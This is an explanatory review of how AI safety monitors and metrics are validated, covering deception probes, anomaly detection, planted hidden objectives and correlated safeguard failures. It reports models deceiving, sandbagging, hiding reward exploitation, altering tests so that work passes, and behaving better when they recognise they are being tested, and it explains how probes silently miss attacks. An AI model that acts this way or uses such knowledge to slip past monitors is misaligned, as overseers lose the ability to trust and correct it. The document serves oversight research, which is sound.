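*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. One of its detectors works when every unfamiliar input is at least some minimum distance from every normal one. Misuse of AI often fails to meet this condition. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) observe that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble ordinary requests for help with defending computer systems.

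*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs instead measure a classifier's uncertainty, or how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data. A classifier may be unsure about a blurred picture of a cat and confident about an object it has never seen. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. Even a detector that did measure unfamiliarity could flag harmless requests that are new and miss harmful ones that are familiar. A safety team that knows what harm it is looking for can instead train a detector on examples of that harm.

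### How researchers train a probe

A probe is a detector of this kind that uses a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception on an open model with 8 billion parameters:

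1. They took 306 true statements and wrote two transcripts for each. One told the model that it was an honest assistant, and the other that it was a deceptive one. In both, the assistant began the same statement, cut off five words before the end, so that it could still finish truthfully or not.
2. They ran the transcripts through the model and recorded the activations at the 12th of its 32 layers, using only the assistant's words.
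3. They looked for a direction, w, that separates the two groups of activations. The simplest choice is the average for the deceptive transcripts minus the average for the honest ones. Another method, logistic regression, adjusts w to classify the examples as well as possible.
4. They scored new text by multiplying its activations by w and adding up the results, w · x. One version averaged this score over all the words in the answer.

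The other versions used only the last word, or learned which words to give more weight.

### Whether a probe is mechanistic

A probe takes a measurement inside a model but does not explain how the model works, though Seth and Sankarapu count probes as mechanistic evidence. Similarly, an engineer may be able to predict a breakdown from a thermometer inside an engine without knowing which part is about to fail or why. By itself, a probe supplies only a correlation between activations and labels, which is the lowest of the degrees of knowledge about a mechanism.

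An intervention can show whether the model uses the direction that a probe found. Bajwa and Poesio added each direction to the model's activations and measured whether the model became more likely to judge a transcript deceptive. The logistic regression probe detected deception with an AUROC of 0.974 on one set of unfamiliar examples, but adding its "deceptive" direction made the model slightly less likely to call the transcript deceptive. The difference-in-means direction made that judgment slightly more likely, as expected, but hardly changed how deceptive the model's own replies were. A direction can therefore detect deception very well without having the causal role its label suggests.

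A probe can also use the wrong cues. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the new datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the original probe had relied on features peculiar to its training examples.

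A result from Yoo and Skapars suggests that some understanding of what a probe responds to can help it work under new conditions. They had an AI model describe what each of 100 directions in the activations seemed to represent and rate how likely each was to be useful elsewhere. Restricting a probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance. Yoo and Skapars call their interpretations descriptive rather than causal because they did not test them by intervention.

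The classification matters most when a company offers a probe as proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu would also require the patching experiment and the comparison across training stages. Without them, a probe is supported only by its track record, like any other metric, and people should ask which conditions that record covers.

### From familiar to unfamiliar data

On held-out examples like their training data, three of the five deception probes in Bajwa and Poesio's study had an AUROC of 1.000, and the others had 0.996 and 0.948. On two unfamiliar datasets pooled together, the best had 0.722. The pooled figure conceals a large difference between the two:

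- In AI Liar, each pair of examples contains the same answer, and only the background information makes it honest or deceptive. For instance, an assistant says that a T-shirt contains no cotton, which is true in one version and false in the other. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.992.
- In Roleplaying, the honest and deceptive answers themselves differ, as when a student either admits to poor planning or invents a family emergency. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.706.

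The training data resembled AI Liar because both contained identical answers in different contexts. Roleplaying supplied 742 of the 796 pooled examples, so the pooled result mostly reflects that harder set. An evaluator who tested only on AI Liar would have concluded that the probe worked well on unfamiliar data.

The loss is greater at the low false-alarm rates that a running monitor needs. The table follows one strong probe for each of the three behaviours in the study:

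| Behaviour | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Detected at 1% false alarms, familiar | Detected at 1% false alarms, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | 0.722 | Too few examples | 7.5% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.996 | 0.755 | 94.4% | 7.3% |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 0.976 | 0.879 | 86.2% | 20.0% |

Even these detection rates apply only if someone can set the threshold using labelled examples from the new data. A threshold set on the old data might produce far more false alarms or catch even less.

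Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier trained a similar probe on a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and got a much better result, an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible explanation, because larger models seem to represent truth and falsehood more clearly. But they also cite a comparison of one probe for high-stakes situations on models with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, where the AUROC rose only from 0.887 to 0.916. Differences in training data or method may therefore explain part of the gap. Training the same deception probe on both models would help separate these explanations.

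Other detectors fail in the opposite direction, by raising false alarms. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell machine-written text from human writing. On new subjects, the classifiers often labelled human writing as machine-made with near certainty. One had an AUROC of 0.920 on a new collection but detected only 4.2% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A company using such a classifier would probably learn of the false alarms from the people it wrongly flagged.

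### Long inputs to Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers encountered a less obvious failure when they developed probes for Gemini, the company's main language model, to detect requests for cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones takes a lot of compute, and then tested them on both short and long prompts. Some of the long prompts contained about a million tokens.

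| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The attention probe combines the scores of all tokens in a weighted average. On long prompts it produced no false alarms but missed almost nine in ten attacks. This was a silent break, because an operator who saw only the probe's alarms would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The researchers found the failure because they had built long test prompts with known labels.

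Understanding how the probe combined its scores was enough to repair it, even without understanding how Gemini represents cyberattacks. Averaging scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short passage. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this but raises more false alarms. Averaging over short stretches gave a better balance. Training on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost. This mechanistic account of one small part of the metric helped fix a known failure, but it would not have predicted failures with other causes.

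Kramár and colleagues combined all their error rates into a weighted average that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 3.53%. The probe they selected, which averages over ten tokens, missed 3% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.64%. The weights are reasonable for a service in which attacks are rare, but the weighted average alone would have made the attention probe's failure look minor.

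### When harm is rare

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of harmful conversations, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. If a probe detected 7.5% of real cases at the same false-alarm rate, as the best deception probe did on unfamiliar data, about one alarm in 1,300 would be real.

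Ninety-nine false alarms for each real one may be tolerable if an alarm only starts a second automatic check, but not if it closes a customer's account. If the detector catches 95% of real cases, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alarms to be real. A company that used the conformal rule would need at least that many calibration examples, because the smallest possible p-value with n examples is 1/(n + 1).

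A second monitor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, and applied only to the first monitor's alarms, it would leave about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. In practice, the requests that fool one monitor may fool the other. For example, both might flag a security engineer's legitimate question. Kramár and colleagues instead let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the difference was within a wide margin of error.

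The absence of an alarm is also evidence, but its strength depends on the detection rate. With a 1% false alarm rate, it cuts the odds of harm about twentyfold if the monitor detects 95% of harmful cases, but by only about 7% if the monitor detects 7.5% of them. A company that cites a lack of alarms as evidence of safety therefore has to know the detection rate under current conditions, and measuring that rate requires harmful cases with reliable labels.

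### Why deception is hard to label

Reliable labels are especially scarce for deception. Researchers at Google DeepMind explain why in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are concerned with *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Recognising it requires knowing what the model believes and wants, as well as whether its statement is false. They describe three difficulties:

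- A model may deceive by reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers after a certain phrase may have no aim of misleading anyone.
- A model may be playing a part. In one test, a prompt cast the model as an agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini lied, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and voice, as if it were writing fiction.
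- A prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this under questioning so firmly that they thought it might really have accepted the claim. In that case its false statement would be honest.

Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 30% of the examples labelled deceptive are actually role-play, and a perfect detector of strategic deception scores them like honest examples. Its measured AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A detector of role-play could score well on the same test and be useless for catching strategic deception. The same doubt applies to the results on Roleplaying, since its scenarios have the model speak as a character with a reason to lie.

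Smith and colleagues consider several ways to get labelled examples of deception and find none sufficient. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could use a model's written reasoning as a source of labels, since current models usually write out complicated plans. That works for today's models, but a detector tested this way might recognise only plans that a model writes out. Researchers could also create a known case by training a model to deceive, but it would be unclear whether the model had learned a strategy or a reflex. Studying deception in ordinary use makes the examples more realistic but often harder to label.

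They leave open whether existing detectors will fail on strategic deception. A probe trained on simple lies might also work on elaborate ones, but at present nobody can check. They argue that it would work only if different deceptions had something in common inside the model. Interrogation works on people, as far as it does, because lying often causes stress, and a model might have no equivalent. A chess program can often make a particular kind of attacking move without any component that represents that kind of move, because it finds each instance through a general search. If deception arises in a similar way, there is no reason to expect a probe trained on some instances to detect the others.

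### Whether an output arose for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, does not require examples of deception. It checks whether a model produced its output in the usual way. For example, a coding model may report that a program passed its tests because the program works, or because the model changed the tests. The report is the same in both cases, but the internal processes behind it may differ. A detector that picked up this difference could reveal a failure that the report does not show.

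In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detectors on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. They then trained the detectors on easy questions with names of the first kind, and tested whether the detectors could separate the two kinds of behaviour on harder questions with new names.

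One of the standard detectors measures how far a new set of activations, x, lies from the trusted ones:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. With a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. A small change in an activation that is usually steady can therefore raise d more than a large change in one that varies a lot.

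The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on one model and 0.791 on the other. Its scores were similar, at 0.926 and 0.806, when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. But performance varied greatly between tasks. On the weaker model, every average for non-arithmetic tasks was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Combining detectors would probably add little, because tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the others.

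Anomaly detectors measure whether activations are statistically unusual, without identifying the process that produced them. In an earlier version of one test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. Adding more names made detection harder on almost every task. A legitimate change can also look unusual. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so a detector could flag the hard questions because the answers changed, even if the reasoning had not.

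The scores of 0.936 and 0.791 also came from detectors that had access to the unlabelled test cases in advance. That access is realistic for a company that can collect strange cases and improve its detector over time. But when a single failure would be a disaster, the detector has to recognise the behaviour the first time it occurs. Detectors that had seen only trusted examples did somewhat worse. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to test them.

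## Evidence that can take the place of a mechanism

A mechanistic account would help a decision-maker mainly by showing where the correlation between metric and target ends. But a climber who knew no physics could also have learned that barometers are a misleading guide to the weather at altitude, by carrying them up a few mountains on clear days. Evaluators can likewise try a safety metric in conditions where it has no track record, forecast results before seeing them, or plant known dangers and check whether the metric detects them. These tests can reveal some of the conditions in which the metric stops working, though they don't explain why it works elsewhere.

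### Holding out whole regimes

Evaluators usually check a metric on a random part of their data, which gives little evidence of how well it works under other conditions. In a harder check, they set aside all the data from one model family, training method or period, fit the metric to the rest, and test it on the omitted group. They repeat this for each group in turn.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes for malicious prompts by holding out whole datasets, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with the usual random split, but 0.912 on datasets it had not seen. Most datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by recognising where a prompt came from. That was not the whole reason for the drop, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five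 datasets that contained a real mixture of both.

Accuracy also differs widely between collections, which the average doesn't show. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 collections. Accuracy typically varied by 25 to 30 points depending on which collection was omitted, compared with about 1 point between random parts of the same data. A decision-maker needs to see the worst results, because nobody knows which collection the next batch of real prompts will resemble.

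Evaluators also have to test the metric on held-out cases that differ from the training data in the same way that deployment will. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained to detect lies in one model family also detected them in other families, with AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.98. That is encouraging for moving a probe from one small model to another. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and had been instructed to tell every lie, so the experiment provides no evidence about large models or about lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

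Testing a metric on models from a later period than those used to calibrate it comes closest to the problem developers face. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a way to measure models that already solve nearly every task in a benchmark. The method predicts how a new model will do on hard tasks by having a judge model compare how the new model and older ones solved the same easy tasks. When calibrated on each half-year and tested on the next, it had an average squared error of 0.26 for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, compared with 1.37 for assigning each new model the older models' average.

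The same method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025. Its squared error was 0.24 for three new models without reasoning training but 6.20 for five of the first open reasoning models, and it underestimated all five. Hiding the models' written reasoning from the judge removed only about half the error. An evaluator who had validated the method only on the two latest periods would not have known it could fail like this.

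The obvious objection is that every held-out regime lies in the past, and the next one may be stranger than any of them. A simple argument shows what the check can still establish. Suppose evaluators have tested a metric on k held-out regimes, and the next regime resembles them about as much as they resemble one another. Each of the k + 1 regimes is then equally likely to produce the largest error, so the chance that the next one does worse than all the others is

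1/(k + 1)

With 17 regimes this is about 6%, and with four it is 20%. If the next model comes from a fundamentally new training method, the assumption fails and the figure no longer applies. The best response is to hold out the largest past changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and to treat any bigger change as outside the range evaluators have checked.

### Forecasting results before seeing them

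Someone who understands how test results carry over to new conditions should be able to say in advance what new tests will show. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposes to examine this ability directly. In his main example, a regulator examines a company:

1. The company submits a model together with its test results.
2. The regulator builds further tests of the same kind with more varied inputs, and describes them to the company.
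3. The company predicts whether the model will succeed at each one, in a setting where it cannot run them.
4. Somebody runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the company's yes-or-no answers are right about half the time, it probably doesn't know how its own results generalise, and the regulator can ask for more tests or stricter monitoring.

A good score means little without a baseline. Chan suggests comparing the company's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Even crude baselines can be hard to beat. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict their own behaviour. On one test of sycophancy, a model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.20 with its actual behaviour, even though it had seen the exact questions. The average behaviour of other models was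 a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.37.

OpenAI has made a large forecast of this kind about its own products. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations between users and an earlier model, with the new model writing the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers froze their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

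Across several GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. This comparison includes only misbehaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, in categories that both methods covered. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than the much simpler forecast that nothing would change, though it did better in 11 of 20 categories.

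That tie counts against the simulation less than it seems to, because a forecast of no change will do well while conditions stay the same. Among the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation beat that forecast in 8. This comparison is more relevant to detecting a regime shift, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in nine, and nobody can identify those categories in advance.

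The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including their tools. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They therefore had a specific reason to trust later forecasts less when the simulated environment differs from the real one.

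Outsiders can try the same method with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts for recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. The old conversations contain hardly any long tasks or tool use, and for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with these, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

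A record of good forecasts is evidence about the forecasters' judgement in untested conditions. A company relies on that judgement when it releases a model, because a release always exposes the model to conditions the tests didn't include. Chan himself raises the main objection, that a company that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. If the new tests also look safe, that may be enough, but they too cover only the conditions they include.

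A forecast can be scored only if someone eventually observes the outcome. For novel weapons, evaluators can only ask for forecasts of related tests and hope that skill at predicting those carries over to the weapons themselves. Chan points out that underestimating a danger may do more harm than overestimating it, but that companies will learn to exaggerate if a regulator punishes only underestimates. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind each forecast.

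### Planting known flaws

Some dangers have no past cases to hold out for testing and no outcomes to forecast. For example, nobody has a collection of frontier models known to have developed hidden objectives of their own. Researchers can make a substitute by training a flaw into a model, then asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. They call the flawed model a *model organism*, after the mice and flies used in biology.

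In the blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu cite, four teams examined a model that its makers had trained to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. It also mentions a game in which auditors who could only converse with models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Such games are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the same one.

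*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so that researchers can repeat the exercise many times. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent questions a model, sometimes with extra tools, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

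The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with conversation alone. The best tool, which has another model write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examine a model's internals helped somewhat with the easiest models but did worse than the best methods that don't.

Success depended as much on how researchers had planted a behaviour as on the tools. It averaged 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. The lower the success rate, the weaker the evidence from an audit that finds nothing. At a 22.2% success rate, even if auditors never raise false alarms, finding nothing lowers the odds of such a flaw by a factor of only 1.3.

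Researchers also have to confirm that the flaw exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller *AuditBench* models against preregistered criteria. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. If the other six had no real flaw to find, a perfect detector would score only 54% on this set. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that the altered model should remain about as capable as the original, because a damaged model is weak evidence of how capable models behave.

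A more serious objection is that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. One tool, which describes a model's activations in words, identified 41.1% of the quirks in models trained directly and 16.3% in models that learned them by imitating another model's answers.

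Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on flaws planted in many different ways, including the imitation method, and reporting how strongly each model shows its flaw. An evaluator who wants a cautious figure can then use the detection rate for the hardest method instead of the average. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because Szablewski and colleagues expect flaws that enter earlier in training to be even harder to detect. Planted flaws are therefore more useful for exposing a bad detector than for certifying a good one, since there is little reason to trust a detector with subtle flaws if it misses crude planted ones.

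### Combining metrics

If no single metric is good enough, a company can require a model to pass several. Suppose each of two tests misses 10% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Now suppose a share c of dangerous models passes both tests for the same reason, perhaps because these models recognise when somebody is testing them. Among the rest, each test independently misses a share q. Then

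miss rate of one test = c + (1 − c)q
miss rate of both = c + (1 − c)q²

If c is 5%, q has to be about 5.3% for each test to miss 10% overall. The two tests together then miss about 5.3%, five times as much as the simple multiplication suggests. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps:

| Number of tests | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
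| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for making AI safe. They compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions that would make one fail would also make others fail.

Measurements on real safeguards closely match the invented figures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied systems that block dangerous actions by AI agents, using 560 actions that they should have stopped. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Together they missed 5.2%, whereas independent judges would have missed 1.1%. A list of fixed rules for matching suspicious text missed 13.4% by itself but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

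A company should therefore choose a second test that fails differently from the first, even if it is less accurate. Yang found that extra rules cut the rule list's own misses by 20% but didn't catch any of the actions that three judges had let through. The advantage of mixing methods is also limited. The rule list missed 52.9% of actions from a field its rules did not target, and the study did not test attempts to defeat both safeguards at once.

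Using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent failures either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of code written by language models, in which a majority vote among five gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given.

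Agreement between two metrics can mislead if both mainly measure something other than the property of interest. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often the models misbehaved in old public chats. The order almost matched the one from Petri, an automated audit designed to look for severe misconduct, with a rank correlation of 0.973. The chats might reveal something about severe misconduct, but both rankings might also mainly reflect common faults such as inventing facts. In that case, the second ranking adds almost no evidence about severe misconduct beyond what the first provides.

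To measure how often two tests fail together, evaluators need known dangerous cases. The main source is models with deliberately planted flaws, and there are too few of them. Even if each of the 56 *AuditBench* models were caught by at least one of the two tests, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate would be 5.2%. That result could barely distinguish independent tests from tests with a shared cause that makes both miss 5% of cases. The 56 models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than 56 independent cases would.

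### Partial mechanisms as triggers for re-testing

A company can know one way a metric could fail without understanding everything about it. That knowledge is often enough to set a trigger, a condition under which the company stops trusting the metric until somebody has tested it again. A useful trigger is one that people can observe without waiting for harm, and the company should choose it before knowing whether the next model will set it off.

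| Known way for the metric to fail | Possible trigger |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning raises ability without lowering pretraining loss | The developer uses more of it than for any model in the record |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | It voices awareness much more often in tests than in real use |
| A probe responds to the source of a text | The service starts to receive text from a new source |
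| Simulated tools differ from real ones | The model gains a tool that the simulation does not reproduce |

Evaluation awareness already warrants a trigger. According to OpenAI, it has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Because it can affect every such test at once, it is also the most likely common cause of error when a company combines several of them.

Fomin offers an example of how researchers can find a trigger without a full explanation. He re-expressed the activations as separate features and looked at how much weight the probe gave each one. Then he removed one dataset at a time, retrained the probe, and recorded the smallest fraction of its original weight that the feature kept:

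retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

A value near 1 means that the feature matters regardless of which datasets are present, while a value near or below zero means that the probe was relying on a particular dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were unreliable in this way. The measure identifies features to distrust when prompts come from a new source, though it doesn't explain how a model represents an attack.

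Incidents can also trigger new tests. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a long-running model after it caused several incidents, then turned the failures into tests. Improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This approach requires a failure to happen first, which is tolerable for a model used inside a company but unacceptable for a weapon.

### Expiry conditions

Triggers cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. For the others, a company can let its trust in a metric lapse after a fixed time or a fixed number of new models unless fresh evidence renews it. Suppose there is a chance h that any new release breaks the correlation. The chance that it survives n releases is

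(1 − h)ⁿ

If h, the chance that a release breaks the metric, is 2% and the company wants to be 95% sure that the metric still works, it can rely on the metric for two releases before testing it again. In practice nobody knows h. Ten releases without a known break are compatible with an h as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, so few track records justify waiting past the next model to retest.

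When outcomes are available, they can show that a relation no longer holds. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score on a benchmark given its pretraining compute. They drew a curve that 98% of existing models fell below and checked it on later models. If the relation still holds, about 2% of the later models should land above the curve. If 8 of 100 did, chance would be a poor explanation, because if the relation held and the models were independent, at least that many would land above the curve only about once in a thousand times.

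On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 points of its target. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve. Zhang and colleagues refit the curve when too many models score above it, and they can do so without knowing which new training method was responsible. The procedure suits targets that are easy to measure, but it could not detect that a low score on a virology test no longer indicated low danger.

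### Safety margins

A company can also leave a safety margin by acting before the metric reaches the highest level it will accept. Suppose it will accept no more than 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies. The OpenAI forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, so a five-fold margin looks reasonable, and the company would approve a model if its forecast rate was below 2 per 100,000.

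The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7, which would have passed, but the real rate was 35.2, more than three times the limit. A margin large enough for the worst known error would require forecasts below about 0.5. That would be safer, but it would also hold back many acceptable models. Engineers can calculate how much stronger than its load a bridge should be because they know the forces involved. Without a mechanism, a metric's margin can only be based on past errors, so it protects against a regime shift only if the shift is no worse than those already recorded.

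### Raising an alarm and giving clearance

How much of this evidence is enough depends on the decision. By the earlier calculation, a company should withhold a model when the probability of danger, p, is above B/(A + B), where A is the loss from releasing a dangerous model and B the loss from withholding a safe one. This is the same as withholding when the odds of danger, p/(1 − p), are above B/A. If a wrong release is a thousand times as bad as a wrong delay, the company should withhold the model when the odds are above 0.001.

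Now add a metric that flags only 30% of dangerous models but just 1% of safe ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 0.30/0.01, or 30. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. The table applies it to two cases, with the same limit of 0.001:

| Model | Odds before | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small update, danger 0.01% likely | 0.0001: release | 0.003: withhold | 0.00007: release |
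| New frontier model, danger 5% likely | 0.053: withhold | 1.6: withhold | 0.037: withhold |

The metric is valuable for the small update because an alarm would reverse the decision, but it is useless for the frontier model because neither result would change the decision. A metric with few false positives but many misses can be fit for raising an alarm but not for giving clearance.

To clear the frontier model, the company needs tests that together miss fewer than about 1.9% of dangerous models. Two tests that each miss 10% would be good enough if they failed independently, but not with the 5% common cause. Even tests that never missed a dangerous model under the old conditions would be inadequate if there were a 2% chance of a silent break, meaning that conditions had changed so that every dangerous model now passed. The same 2% chance would hardly affect an alarm, which would multiply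 the odds of danger by 29.4 instead of 30.

A company can also change the decision to suit the evidence it has. Suppose it first releases the frontier model only to vetted users, under close monitoring, and this cuts the harm from a mistake from a thousand times B to twenty times B. The limit on the odds then rises to 0.05. If the weak metric gives no warning, the odds are 0.037, which is low enough for this limited release but still far too high for a general one.

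Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the probability of danger before testing, so the calculation gives a false impression of precision. But a company that releases a model is acting on some probability whether or not it names one, and outsiders can use the formula to infer it. If the company accepts the thousandfold cost ratio and relies on a single test that misses 10% of dangerous models, it must already have believed the chance of danger was below about 1%. Outsiders can then ask what evidence it had for that belief.
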